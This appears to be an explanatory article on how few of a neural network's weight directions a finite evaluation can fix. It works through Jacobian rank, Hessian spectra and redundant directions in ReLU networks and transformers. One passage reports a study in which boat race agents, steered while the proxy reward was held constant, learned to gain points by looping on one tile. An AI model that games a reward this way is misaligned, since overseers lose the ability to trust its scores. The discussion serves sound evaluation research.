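# How much of a neural network's behavior a finite evaluation set leaves undetermined

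## What does it mean for an evaluation to leave behavior undetermined?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. It passes an input through layers of simple units called neurons, and each weight sets the strength of a connection between two neurons. A training algorithm, not a programmer, chooses the weights. It runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can have many billions of weights. A language model outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and software builds a text by picking one token after another.

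Developers learn how a finished network behaves mainly by trying it out. They run it on a finite list of inputs and, for each one, record the full output probabilities, a text, or only whether the answer passed. These inputs and records make up the evaluation set, and the source of the inputs is called the evaluation distribution. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions, and gives formulas for how far the average score on the test is likely to be from the population average. For 1,000 independent pass/fail questions and a score of 90 percent, the standard error is just under one percentage point. That figure applies to an average over questions from the same source and does not cover out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs of a kind that the source does not produce.

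The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "evaluation gap" to mean that systems often look more useful in tests before release than in practice, because the tests miss much of the complexity of real tasks. Part of the difficulty is mathematical and would remain even if the questions were well designed. An evaluation leaves behavior undetermined when two networks with different weights produce the same records on the evaluation set but different outputs on some other input.

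Scientists who fit equations to measurements have long worked on the same problem, which they call identifiability. In *Think before you fit*, a guide for systems biologists, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) call a model identifiable when different parameter values always lead to different distributions of the observed data. For a neural network, we can ask whether the observations determine the weights, or only whether they determine the function, meaning the output for every possible input. A safety test needs to determine only the function, because two sets of weights that compute the same function behave identically.

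### Four weights and two test inputs

A function with four weights is enough to show how this works:

f(x) = a₁ + a₂ + bx + cx²

Suppose all four weights equal 1. The evaluation set consists of the inputs x = 0 and x = 1, and the testers record the exact outputs, f(0) = 2 and f(1) = 4.

If we raise b by t and lower c by t, the tested outputs are still 2 and 4, because both terms are zero at x = 0 and the two changes cancel at x = 1. At x = 2, bx grows by 2t and cx² shrinks by 4t, so f(2) changes by −2t. It drops from 8 to 6 when t = 1 and rises to 108 when t = −50. All of these values are consistent with the two recorded outputs.

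Raising a₁ and lowering a₂ by the same amount also leaves both records unchanged, but here the output stays the same at x = 2 and at every other input, because the function depends on a₁ and a₂ only through their sum.

Both of these are weight directions, ways of changing all the weights at once in constant proportions. A direction is fixed if it changes the recorded outputs on the evaluation set. For example, raising a₁ alone is a fixed direction because it moves f(0) and f(1) together. A direction is unseen if it leaves the recorded outputs unchanged. An unseen direction is redundant if it doesn't change the output on any input, as with the trade between a₁ and a₂, and open if it changes the output on some input outside the evaluation set, as with the trade between b and c.

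A network with p weights has p independent directions. Here p is four, and two of the directions are fixed, one is open and one is redundant. These directions can be combined to give others. For example, making both trades at once gives a direction that is still unseen, and it is open because it changes f(2). A random direction will almost always change the records, because an unseen one must keep both a₁ + a₂ and b + c exactly constant.

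*Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) uses a simpler version of this example, a quadratic with three parameters and two observations, which leaves one degree of freedom. The fourth weight adds the redundant direction, which shows why not every unseen direction is dangerous.

### The count for any network

For a larger network the bookkeeping goes into a table, the Jacobian. It has a row for each recorded output and a column for each weight, and each entry gives the change in that output per small change in that weight. For the four-weight function, with the untested input x = 2 added below the two tested ones, it looks like this:

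| Input | a₁ | a₂ | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 (tested) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1 (tested) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 2 (untested) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A direction's effect on an output is the sum of each entry in that output's row times the change in the corresponding weight. Raising b by 1 and lowering c by 1 changes the output at x = 1 by 1 − 1 = 0 and the output at x = 2 by 2 − 4 = −2. The null space of a matrix is the set of all changes that it maps to zero, so the null space of the evaluation Jacobian is the set of unseen directions. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The dimension of the null space is the number of columns minus the rank, by a standard theorem of linear algebra.

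The general count follows at once. Let E be the evaluation set, D a second set of inputs, and J the Jacobian for whichever inputs its subscript names:

- fixed directions = rank J_E
- directions open with respect to D = rank J_(E and D together) − rank J_E
- directions that change nothing on E or D = p − rank J_(E and D together)

Adding the rows for D either raises the rank or leaves it unchanged, and each increase of one removes one direction from the null space. In the example, the two tested rows have rank 2 and all three rows have rank 3, so there are two fixed directions, one open direction and one left over. The only assumption about the network is that its outputs vary smoothly with its weights near the current values, and for most networks the result holds only for small changes to the weights. Miani and colleagues use the same comparison of ranks: if adding the rows for a new input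 raises the rank, then the linear approximation's predictions on that input vary across weights that all agree on the training data.

A direction that changes nothing on E or D may still change the output on a third input, so the qualifier "with respect to D" is necessary. In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) count the directions that are redundant on all inputs. They take the highest rank that any finite set of inputs can produce and subtract it from the number of weights. The result can depend on the current values of the weights. For a network with seven weights, they find two redundant directions at one setting and five at another.

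How much an evaluation leaves undetermined also depends on which inputs the testers use, not only on how many. Grigsby and colleagues analyze a single neuron with two weights, w and b, which outputs wx + b when that is positive and zero otherwise. If wx + b is negative on every tested input, the Jacobian is all zeros and the evaluation fixes neither weight, however many inputs it has. One tested input where wx + b is positive fixes one direction, and two different ones fix both. Something similar happens in trained networks. Experiments in *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) indicate that the Jacobian's rank may reach its maximum on corrupted or highly random inputs. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports about 600 directions that barely affect a network's predictions on a test set of handwritten digits, but no such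 cluster when the inputs are white noise. Whichever inputs are used, the rank can't exceed the number of recorded outputs, so a network with far more weights than recorded outputs has mostly unseen directions.

Testing the polynomial at x = 2 turns its open direction into a fixed one, but its redundant direction remains because no test can separate a₁ from a₂. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) makes a related distinction. More informative data may cure practical unidentifiability, which comes from insufficient or poor data, but cannot remove the structural kind, which comes from the form of the model. Open directions also closely fit a warning from Preston and colleagues that parameters the data cannot identify, and that do not matter in the setting of the fit, can become critical when someone uses the model to predict outside that setting.

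### What counts as an unchanged result

Any such count depends on what the testers record. On a multiple-choice question, they can record the probability a language model gives to the correct option, or they can let the model answer and mark the answer right or wrong. Miller recommends using the probability where possible because it removes sampling noise. If the model always picks the likeliest option, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for the correct option get the same mark. The rank formula is of little use for such marks because they change only at a threshold, so a small enough change to the weights in any direction leaves every mark the same, unless an answer is exactly on the threshold. If the testers of the polynomial record only whether f(0) and f(1) are positive, a₁ can take any value above −1 with the other weights left at 1. Counts based on full output probabilities therefore give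 the best case for how much the evaluation determines.

An average score contains even less information. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) studied language models after compression, which reduces the resources needed to run a model, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. Answers flipped from right to wrong and from wrong to right in similar proportions, so accuracy hardly moved. A larger audit, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them the two models had identical accuracy, yet in half of those 145 they differed in correctness on more than 7 percent of the questions. The most extreme case was a test of 198 questions, on which 17.17 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and the same percentage went from wrong to right. As the audit points out,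 an exact balance is more likely to arise by chance in a short test, but a developer could still have truthfully reported no change in accuracy when about a third of the answers had changed between right and wrong.

"Unchanged" can mean exactly the same or the same within a tolerance. Exact agreement works well for polynomials but poorly for large models in use, which can give different outputs for the same input. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial language model APIs give varying answers even when set to always pick the most likely token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such variation to rounding in low-precision arithmetic. With the same weights, one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9 percent depending on the number and type of processors and on how many questions they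 handled at a time.

A tolerance can change the count a good deal. Suppose the testers try the polynomial at x = 0 and x = 0.01 instead. The rank is still 2, so two directions are fixed by the exact count. But raising b by 0.1 now changes the second recorded output by only 0.001, while changing f(2) by 0.2. Testers who ignore differences below 0.01 will miss this change and a change of the same size in c. For changes of this size, only one direction is fixed in practice, and two of the other three are open.

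For real networks, researchers usually set the tolerance on an average. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a network's outputs drift from the original's as a mean squared difference over a finite set of inputs. In one set of experiments, a direction counts as approximately unchanged if a step of 1 percent of the size of the weights raises half that mean by at most 0.05. A flat direction, along which the average loss barely rises, therefore meets a looser condition than an unseen direction. A mean squared change of 0.0001 over 10,000 outputs could come from a shift of 0.01 in every output or from a shift of 1 in a single output. For a safety test, the single large shift may be the one that matters.

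Finally, the answer can depend on whether we consider only small changes to the current weights or all possible weights. For the polynomial it makes no difference, because its outputs are linear in the weights, so the trade between b and c works for t = 50 as well as for t = 0.01. In a neural network the weights multiply one another, and the set of weights with the same outputs is curved. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network of two weights whose output for positive inputs is w₁w₂x, provided w₂ is positive. Start with both weights at 1 and test at x = 1. Raising one weight and lowering the other by t changes the output from 1 to 1 − t². The Jacobian's linear approximation gives no change in this direction, which is nearly right for t = 0.01, where the output is 0.9999, but not for t = 0.5, where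 it is 0.75.

Moving further through the weights without changing the outputs requires following a curved path. Huang and colleagues do this by taking a small step in the approximate null space, correcting the outputs with a few steps of ordinary training, and recomputing the null space when the drift grows too large. This search still reaches only weights connected to its starting point. Preston and colleagues give the example of a sum of two decaying exponentials with different rates. Swapping the rates leaves the sum unchanged, although any small change to them alters it. A local count of free directions can therefore be zero even when distant parameters give identical outputs. In a large network, distant weights that match on the evaluation set need not behave identically on other inputs, and the Jacobian at one set of weights doesn't show how many such alternatives exist.

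### What is possible, what someone could do and what training produces

An open direction shows that the weights allow different behavior with the same test results. It does not show that anyone could find that behavior on purpose, and still less that ordinary training would lead to it. These three claims are easy to confuse in arguments about evaluation.

In the polynomial, the two test results allow every value of f(2). Someone who knows the test inputs can choose a value, say 108, and work out the t that produces it. Ordinary training produces one particular value, which depends on the starting weights. Suppose gradient descent, the standard training method, starts with all weights at zero and fits the two outputs f(0) = 2 and f(1) = 4. Only the error at x = 1 affects b and c, and it changes them by equal amounts, so they rise together. Training ends with all four weights at 1 and f(2)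 = 8. If b starts at 3 instead, it stays 3 above c, and training ends with b = 2.5, c = −0.5 and f(2) = 5.

Huang and colleagues give a less artificial example. In the game boat race, an agent is supposed to travel clockwise around a track. It earns a proxy reward of 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise, so it can cheat by stepping on and off a single tile. The researchers trained ten agents on the true goal, progress around the track, and all ten followed the track. They then changed each agent's weights step by step to steer it toward different actions while keeping the proxy reward roughly constant. The three agents whose behavior changed most had stopped going around the track and were collecting points from one tile.

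A tester who recorded only the proxy reward could hardly have distinguished these three from the originals. The weights could therefore produce the cheating policy at about the same recorded reward, and a deliberate search found it in three of ten cases. Ordinary training on the true goal had produced it in none. Training on the proxy reward might well have had a different result, but these ten runs provide no evidence about that.

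## How many weight directions can an evaluation set fix?

An evaluation set can fix at most as many weight directions as there are recorded numbers. If testers run n inputs and record k numbers for each, the evaluation leaves at least p − nk of the network's p independent weight directions undetermined.

Only independent outputs count toward the number of weight directions an evaluation set can fix. A classifier that sorts images into ten classes outputs ten probabilities, but they add up to 1, so the tenth follows from the other nine and each image fixes at most nine directions. Repeating an image fixes no additional directions.

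In many experiments nk is far smaller than p. Huang and colleagues took an image classifier with 22 million weights and held its outputs nearly constant on 512 photographs. The classifier scores 1,000 classes for each photograph, which gives 512,000 scores in total. Even if all the scores are independent, they fix only 2.3 percent of the weight directions.

### From directions to whole sets of weights

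The rank describes small changes to the current weights. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved a related result about all possible weights. It applies to networks whose outputs vary smoothly with their weights and that have more weights than numbers to fit. For such a network, the choices of weights that fit all the numbers exactly generically form a smooth surface of dimension p − nk, unless there are none. "Generically" means that we may first have to change the desired outputs by an arbitrarily small amount.

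In the proof, each number to fit gives one equation in the weights. In ordinary space, one equation usually gives a surface, and a second equation cuts that surface along a curve. Each equation removes one dimension unless two surfaces merely touch. Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth functions, shows that an arbitrarily small change to the desired outputs removes such exceptions.

Cooper also proved that weights fitting every example exist if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples and the neurons use a certain type of smooth activation function. This condition is unnecessary for an evaluation because the targets are the network's own recorded outputs, which its current weights already fit.

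An evaluation leaves at least p − nk weight directions unseen, and redundant directions can make the number higher. Suppose we add a fifth weight to the polynomial, so that it begins with a₁ + a₂ + a₃, and test it at four inputs. Then p − nk is 1, but we can trade a₁, a₂ and a₃ against one another in two independent ways without changing the function. A count that holds only for generic outputs doesn't cover this case. The function is still a quadratic with three free coefficients, so its four outputs always lie on a parabola, and if we change one of them slightly, no weights fit. No weights fit a generic set of four outputs, so the records of an actual network are always an exception. When the rank does reach nk, every unseen direction is the start of a path of weights with exactly the same records.

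*The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) gives a formula for layered networks that shows how the dimension of the surface of exact fits grows with network size. A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 11,301 weights, and fitting 1,000 examples exactly leaves a surface of 10,301 dimensions. Doubling the width of both hidden layers raises that to 41,601 dimensions for the same examples.

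A linear model, such as our polynomial, multiplies each weight by a fixed function of the input and adds up the results. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) proves that if we start with our belief spread evenly over all weight directions of such a model and update it on n observations, where n is less than p, our uncertainty stays exactly the same in p − n dimensions. The weights can also move within a space of p − n dimensions without changing any prediction on the data. After observing the polynomial at x = 0 and x = 1, for example, we know more about a₁ + a₂ and b + c, but no more than before about a₁ − a₂ and b − c.

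The linear theorem holds for steps of any size, without requiring a small change to the data. For a neural network, it applies only to the linear approximation around the current weights, with the rows of the Jacobian replacing the fixed functions.

### The count for a language model

Language models output many more numbers per input than image classifiers do. Meta's Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion weights and gives a probability to each of roughly 128,000 tokens at every position in a text. If testers recorded all of these probabilities, 550,000 positions might be enough to fix every direction, by a simple nk count.

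The number of positions needed is actually higher, because the probabilities at each position all come from a much smaller set of numbers, the 8,192 values in the model's final hidden layer. The model multiplies these values by a large table of weights, the output matrix, to get a score for each token, then turns the scores into probabilities. If we hold the output matrix fixed, any other weight can affect the probabilities at a position only through those 8,192 values, so each position fixes at most 8,192 directions. Dividing 70 billion by 8,192 shows that at least about 8.5 million positions are needed.

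Allowing the output matrix to vary makes little difference. It contains about 1.05 billion weights, and fixing the other 69.5 billion still requires about 8.5 million positions.

The table shows how the limit depends on what testers record for each of 10,000 questions, with the output matrix held fixed.

| Record for each question | Most directions fixed | Share of 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 10,000 | 1 in 7 million |
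| Probabilities of four options | 40,000 | 1 in 1.75 million |
| All token probabilities at one position | 82 million | 0.12 percent |
| All token probabilities at 850 positions | 70 billion | About 100 percent |

An evaluation of the last kind is feasible, but the table gives only upper limits, because similar texts produce similar rows in the Jacobian and some weights may not affect any output in the test. For example, Llama 3 70B uses 8,192 weights to represent each vocabulary token when it appears in the input. If a token never appears in the test, these weights have no effect on any recorded output. They do affect the outputs on texts that contain the token, so the test leaves the directions that change them undetermined. Adding millions of positions won't fix these directions unless the token appears in one of the added texts.

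### Texts and pass marks

A test that records output texts or pass/fail marks instead of probabilities fixes no weight directions, provided the software always picks the most likely token and there are no ties. A small enough weight change in any direction then leaves the texts and marks the same. The change is small enough if it moves every probability by less than half the smallest margin between a most likely token and its runner-up.

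An evaluation set still rules out many larger changes, and we can measure the information it provides in bits. A test of 10,000 pass/fail items has 2^10,000 possible sets of results, so it provides at most 10,000 bits. The average score alone has 10,001 possible values, or just over 13 bits. The full text of the answers contains more information. A choice among 128,000 tokens provides at most 17 bits, so 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each provide at most 85 million bits.

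Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, provide a lower estimate of how many bits it takes to single out one function among all those a network can compute. They trained language models on random data, which have no patterns to learn, so a model could improve only by memorizing. As the data set grew, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight for models of the GPT family. A network that can memorize any one of 2^m data sets must be able to compute at least 2^m different functions, so singling out one of them takes at least m bits.

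At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs at least 252 billion bits. The marks from 10,000 items, at one bit each, hold as much information as about 2,800 weights can store.

This extrapolates the figure well beyond the models in the study, the largest of which had 1.5 billion weights. The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per weight in small models of another design trained on random labels, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports earlier estimates of between 2 and 4 for language models. But even 0.78 bits per weight gives 55 billion bits, about 650 times as many as the 10,000 full answers could provide.

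The bit count covers every function the network could compute and treats them as equally likely. Training makes some functions far more likely than others, so the bit count may greatly overstate the uncertainty about a trained model's behavior.

### Random steps

If an evaluation fixes even one weight direction, there is zero chance that a random direction lies entirely within those the evaluation leaves unfixed. In a large network, however, nearly all of a random step can lie in unfixed directions.

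To see why, we can split the step into a part in the null space and a part perpendicular to it, which lies in the fixed subspace. The dimension of the fixed subspace equals the rank. A random step is equally likely to point in any direction, so with p weights, each of p mutually perpendicular directions accounts for 1/p of the step's squared length on average, and the fixed subspace accounts for rank/p. For the polynomial tested at two inputs, this fraction is one half. For 10,000 recorded probabilities and 70 billion weights, it is at most one part in 7 million of the squared length, or about one part in 2,600 of the length.

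So almost every random step changes the records, but often by very little. The size of the change also depends on how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. For a random step of length 1, the average squared change, summed over the records, is the sum of the squared entries in the Jacobian divided by the number of weights, p. For the polynomial, the squared entries add up to 6 and p is 4, so the average is 1.5. For a neural network, the formula holds only for small steps. These results apply to random steps, so someone who computes the null space can still choose a step inside it.

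In an older line of experiments, researchers picked d random directions and trained a network by moving its weights only along combinations of them. They called the smallest d that gave good performance the intrinsic dimension of the task. Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer applied the idea to language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021).

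For a linear model that must fit its data exactly, the intrinsic dimension equals the rank. If all the polynomial's weights start at zero, moving along one random direction will almost never produce both f(0) = 2 and f(1) = 4, but combining two random directions will. In experiments with neural networks, researchers require a good score instead of exact outputs, so the intrinsic dimension depends on the score they choose. It measures how many directions are enough to learn a task, which may be far fewer than the number fixed by an evaluation with full records.

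### Sharp and flat directions in trained networks

The rank counts a direction as fixed even if moving the weights along it barely changes the records. Researchers measure the strength of this effect with the Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives with respect to every pair of weights. It shows how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines a behavioral loss as the mean squared difference between a changed network's outputs and the original's over a set of inputs. The paper uses the training data as inputs, but the definition also works for an evaluation set. The loss has its minimum, zero, at the current weights, and its Hessian there is the Jacobian's transpose times the Jacobian, up to a constant factor. For this loss, the curvature in a direction is therefore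 zero exactly when the direction is unseen.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weights with equal ordinary training loss can compute different functions if those functions do equally well on average.

We can split the weight space into p perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with a curvature (eigenvalue). For the polynomial tested at 0 and 1, the eigenvalues are about 5.24, 0.76, 0 and 0, leaving out the constant factor. Each eigenvalue is the total squared change in the records after a step of length 1 in that direction, so it is zero for the two unseen directions.

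For outputs that are probabilities, researchers often use the Fisher information matrix instead. It gives more weight to changes that would be easier to detect from the model's sampled answers. On a yes/no question, it multiplies the squared change in the log-odds by q(1 − q), where q is the probability of "yes". This factor is 0.25 at q = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at q = 0.99, so the same change in log-odds counts about 25 times as much when the model is undecided. As long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1, the null space is the same as for the recorded probabilities. But if the model answers most of the questions confidently, the matrix will tend to have many very small eigenvalues.

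In Cooper's generic case, the Hessian of a squared-error loss has nk positive eigenvalues wherever the loss is zero, and the other p − nk are zero. In trained networks, researchers usually find a few large eigenvalues and many more close to zero, with no clear drop at nk.

Maddox and colleagues trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points arranged in a spiral, a network small enough for them to compute every eigenvalue. Recording one number per point can fix at most 1,000 weight directions. In their plots, the loss rises steeply along the three sharpest directions but looks constant across the 2,000 flattest, so at most 181 directions visibly affect it. Moving the weights along a random mix of the 500 flattest directions, by half the length of the weight vector, changed none of the classifier's labels. A step about a hundred times smaller along the three sharpest directions noticeably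 changed the boundary between the classes.

Other networks also have spectra concentrated in a few directions. Huang and colleagues trained networks with 4,611 weights on a memory task and found a participation ratio of about 23. This ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, so it would equal m if m eigenvalues were equal and the rest were zero. For a small language model trained on Shakespeare, *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports a largest eigenvalue of about 217, with most of the others near zero. In GPT-2 Medium, a language model with several hundred million weights, 34 directions account for 94.5 percent of the spectrum's "energy", according to *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026).

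These all measure concentration, and the large eigenvalues dominate them. A million directions with tiny positive eigenvalues would hardly change a participation ratio, but each would count toward the rank.

### Spectra of the largest language models

The Hessian of a model with 70 billion weights has about 5 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to compute. But software can multiply the Hessian by a single direction in a small multiple of the time it takes to compute one gradient. The Lanczos method starts from a random direction and repeats this multiplication. After ten rounds, it summarizes the whole spectrum with ten values, each with a share that estimates the fraction of eigenvalues near it. The shares estimate these fractions because a random direction has, on average, 1/p of its squared length along each eigenvector, which is also the basis of the rank/p rule.

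In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) applied this method to a 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek built from a Llama model. On a sample of Wikipedia text, a single value, 0.0145, had almost the entire share. The other nine values ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000 and had a combined share of roughly 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would correspond to about 50 directions out of 70 billion.

Ten values can't describe 70 billion eigenvalues in any detail, and the method merges all eigenvalues of moderate size into the value near zero. On a sample of news text, that value was about 0.000001 instead of 0.0145. The results therefore don't show that only 50 directions matter. Granziol concludes that the method cannot show whether the Hessian has a low rank or just has very many nearly flat directions.

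In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) extended the work to OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. They again used ten rounds, on Wikipedia sequences of only 64 tokens. To save memory, they did not correct the rounding errors that build up between rounds and can produce false copies of eigenvalues. They saw no obvious sign of such errors after ten rounds, but they call the plot "only indicative" because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data.

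Both large models had strongly negative eigenvalues, so the loss on these texts curves downward in some directions. A behavioral loss can't curve downward at the current weights because it is already at its minimum there. These spectra describe the average loss on a sample of text, not the recorded outputs. A direction may look flat in the average loss because better predictions on some tokens offset worse ones on others, but an evaluation that recorded every probability would detect the difference.

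Results from smaller models also don't settle whether more text reveals more sharp directions. Granziol studied a model with 1.5 billion weights and found more large eigenvalues as the news sample grew. Granziol and Juarev tested a model with 160 million weights on text like its training data and found that using 30 times as much text hardly changed the spectrum.

We also can't simplify the problem by treating each layer separately. Granziol and Juarev took a language model with 600 million weights and compared its full Hessian with a version that ignores interactions between layers. When they multiplied each by the same random directions, the simplified version's average error was 94 percent of the size of the correct result.

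### Why the threshold and the units matter

With so many eigenvalues near zero, any count of "important" directions needs a rule for where to stop. Maddox and colleagues use the effective dimensionality, an older measure with a gradual cutoff:

N_eff = sum over all eigenvalues λ of λ / (λ + z)

An eigenvalue much larger than the chosen number z adds almost 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds almost 0. The table shows the formula's results for the polynomial. In the last row, we store the weight b in different units, so the program multiplies the stored number by 1,000 before using it.

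| Test inputs | Nonzero eigenvalues | Rank | N_eff, z = 0.01 | N_eff, z = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 5.24 and 0.76 | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 0.01 | 4.00 and 0.00005 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 0 and 0.01, b in new units | 102 and 1.96 | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

When the test inputs are 0 and 0.01, lowering z raises the effective dimensionality from 1.00 to 1.98. Changing the units of b has almost the same effect, although the polynomial still computes the same function. A step of length 1 in the new units changes b by 1,000 in the old units, so the b direction looks much sharper.

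The rank is 2 in every row of the table. Multiplying a column of the Jacobian by a nonzero number can't make independent rows dependent, or the reverse, and any smooth, reversible relabeling of the weights also preserves the rank. Effective dimensionality depends on the Hessian, which can change under relabeling, so Maddox and colleagues compare it only between models with the same parameterization. In many networks, the weights into and out of a neuron can be rescaled in a way that changes the Hessian but not the function.

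One of their results shows how far effective dimensionality can be from a count of fixed directions. They trained image classifiers of different widths and found that, among those with near-zero training loss, wider networks had lower effective dimensionality and did better on new images. But they computed effective dimensionality from only 100 eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue adds less than 1, so the result had to be below 100, however many directions the training images fixed.

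Comparisons between networks may still be reliable even when the counts aren't. Huang and colleagues measured the share of approximately flat directions in image classifiers, using the tolerance of a 1 percent step described earlier. The share grew with network width and shrank with the number of classes, and both trends held at the other tolerances they tried. We would expect this from the counting limit, because a wider network has more weights and each added class is one more output to preserve.

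Sometimes a gap in the spectrum suggests a threshold. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) compared a network with a linear model that predicts 900 nonzero eigenvalues. When the input data varied equally in all directions, the network's eigenvalues differed noticeably in size on either side of the 900th. When the data varied more in some directions than in others, there was no sharp change there. Most real data vary unevenly, so we can't expect a gap in general.

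Bushnaq and colleagues propose counting directions by how fast the volume of nearby weights with behavioral loss below a cutoff ε shrinks as ε falls. If the loss rises quadratically in m directions and is flat in all the others, the volume is proportional to ε^(m/2). They call twice the exponent the effective parameter count, which in this case equals m. A change of units multiplies all the volumes by the same factor and does not change the exponent, provided we keep the same surrounding region of weights.

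The count still depends on ε. For a single weight w with the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the effective parameter count is close to 1/2 when ε is large, because the w⁴ term dominates, and close to 1 when ε is very small, because the w² term does. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of the cutoff ε an open problem and suggest fitting it to the question being studied. For example, they would set it near the variation between training runs when comparing runs that differ only in their random seed. A sensible cutoff for a safety test would be the smallest change in the outputs that could change the test's verdict.

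## Which weight changes make no difference on any input?

The trade between a₁ and a₂ in the polynomial changes nothing on any input, so no test can detect it and no safety test needs to. Neural networks have redundant directions too. The simplest ones occur in networks of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This network has one input, two ReLUs and six weights, counting the biases:

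f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x + 1) + 5·ReLU(x − 4)

At x = 5 the neurons output 11 and 1, so f(5) = 33 + 5 = 38. If we swap the neurons along with their weights, we get 5·ReLU(x − 4) + 3·ReLU(2x + 1), which is the same function. We can also double the first neuron's incoming weight and bias and halve its outgoing weight, which turns its term into 1.5·ReLU(4x + 2). The neuron then outputs 22 at x = 5, and its term is still 1.5 × 22 = 33.

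Swapping the two neurons changes the weights from (2, 1, 3, 1, −4, 5) to (1, −4, 5, 2, 1, 3) in a single jump, with no smaller version, so it adds no redundant weight direction. Rescaling a neuron adds one because it works with any positive factor, including 1.001. For the first neuron, this direction raises the 2 by 2t and the 1 by t and lowers the 3 by 3t. Where the neuron is active, its three entries in the Jacobian are 3x, 3 and 2x + 1, and moving in this direction leaves the output unchanged to first order because 2 × 3x + 1 × 3 − 3 × (2x + 1) = 0 for every x. Each hidden neuron (one between the input and the output) contributes one such direction.

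### Dead and duplicated neurons

Some neurons contribute many more redundant directions. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) gives the example of a neuron in the second hidden layer or later whose incoming weights and bias are all negative. It receives only the outputs of other ReLUs, which are never negative, so it outputs zero on every input. Small changes to its incoming weights and bias, and any changes to its outgoing weights, have no effect. If the layers on either side have 30 neurons each, this neuron contributes 61 redundant directions instead of one.

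A neuron can also be active and still have no influence. This explains why Grigsby and colleagues find two redundant directions at one setting of the seven-weight network mentioned earlier and five at another. The network has two hidden ReLU neurons and a ReLU output neuron. At the first setting, five numbers describe the function: the positions of two bends, two slopes and a height. At the other setting, one hidden neuron is active only on inputs where the output neuron's sum is negative, so the network outputs zero there whatever that hidden neuron does. Two numbers, the position of one bend and one slope, then describe the whole function.

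Duplicated neurons work like a₁ and a₂. We could replace 3·ReLU(2x + 1) with two neurons that both compute ReLU(2x + 1) and have outgoing weights of 1 and 2. Only the sum of the outgoing weights would affect the output.

A neuron that is inactive on every tested input may be dead, or it may become active on some other input. If it does become active, changes to its weights can alter the output there, so those directions of weight change are open. The test records are the same in both cases.

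### Redundant directions in a transformer

Llama 3 70B, like most large language models, is a transformer. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and blocks of neurons that process each position separately. Each attention layer has several parts called heads, each with four matrices. The query and key matrices produce a score for each pair of positions, and this score sets how much the head copies from one position to the other. The value and output matrices determine what it copies.

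Suppose an attention head's query and key matrices each contain a single weight, 2 in one and 3 in the other. The attention scores depend on these weights only through their product, 6, so 4 and 1.5 would give the same scores. In a real head, each query and key is a list of D numbers. We can multiply the queries by any invertible D × D matrix without changing the scores, as long as we multiply the keys by a matching matrix that cancels it. The invertible matrix we choose has D² entries, so the query and key weights have D² redundant directions. The value and output weights have another D² for the same reason. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that in a standard attention layer with H heads, the number of redundant directions is 1/(2H) of the number of weights.

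Position encodings, which give the model information about word order, can reduce the number of redundant directions. Llama models use rotary encoding, which groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score then depends on the distance between two tokens. A matrix between query and key now cancels only if it gives the same result whether applied before or after these rotations, which leaves one rotation and one scaling for each pair. With D = 128, the number of redundant directions between query and key falls from 16,384 to 128. The number between the value and output matrices stays the same. Older models instead add a fixed list of numbers for each position to the input. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this does not affect the redundancy.

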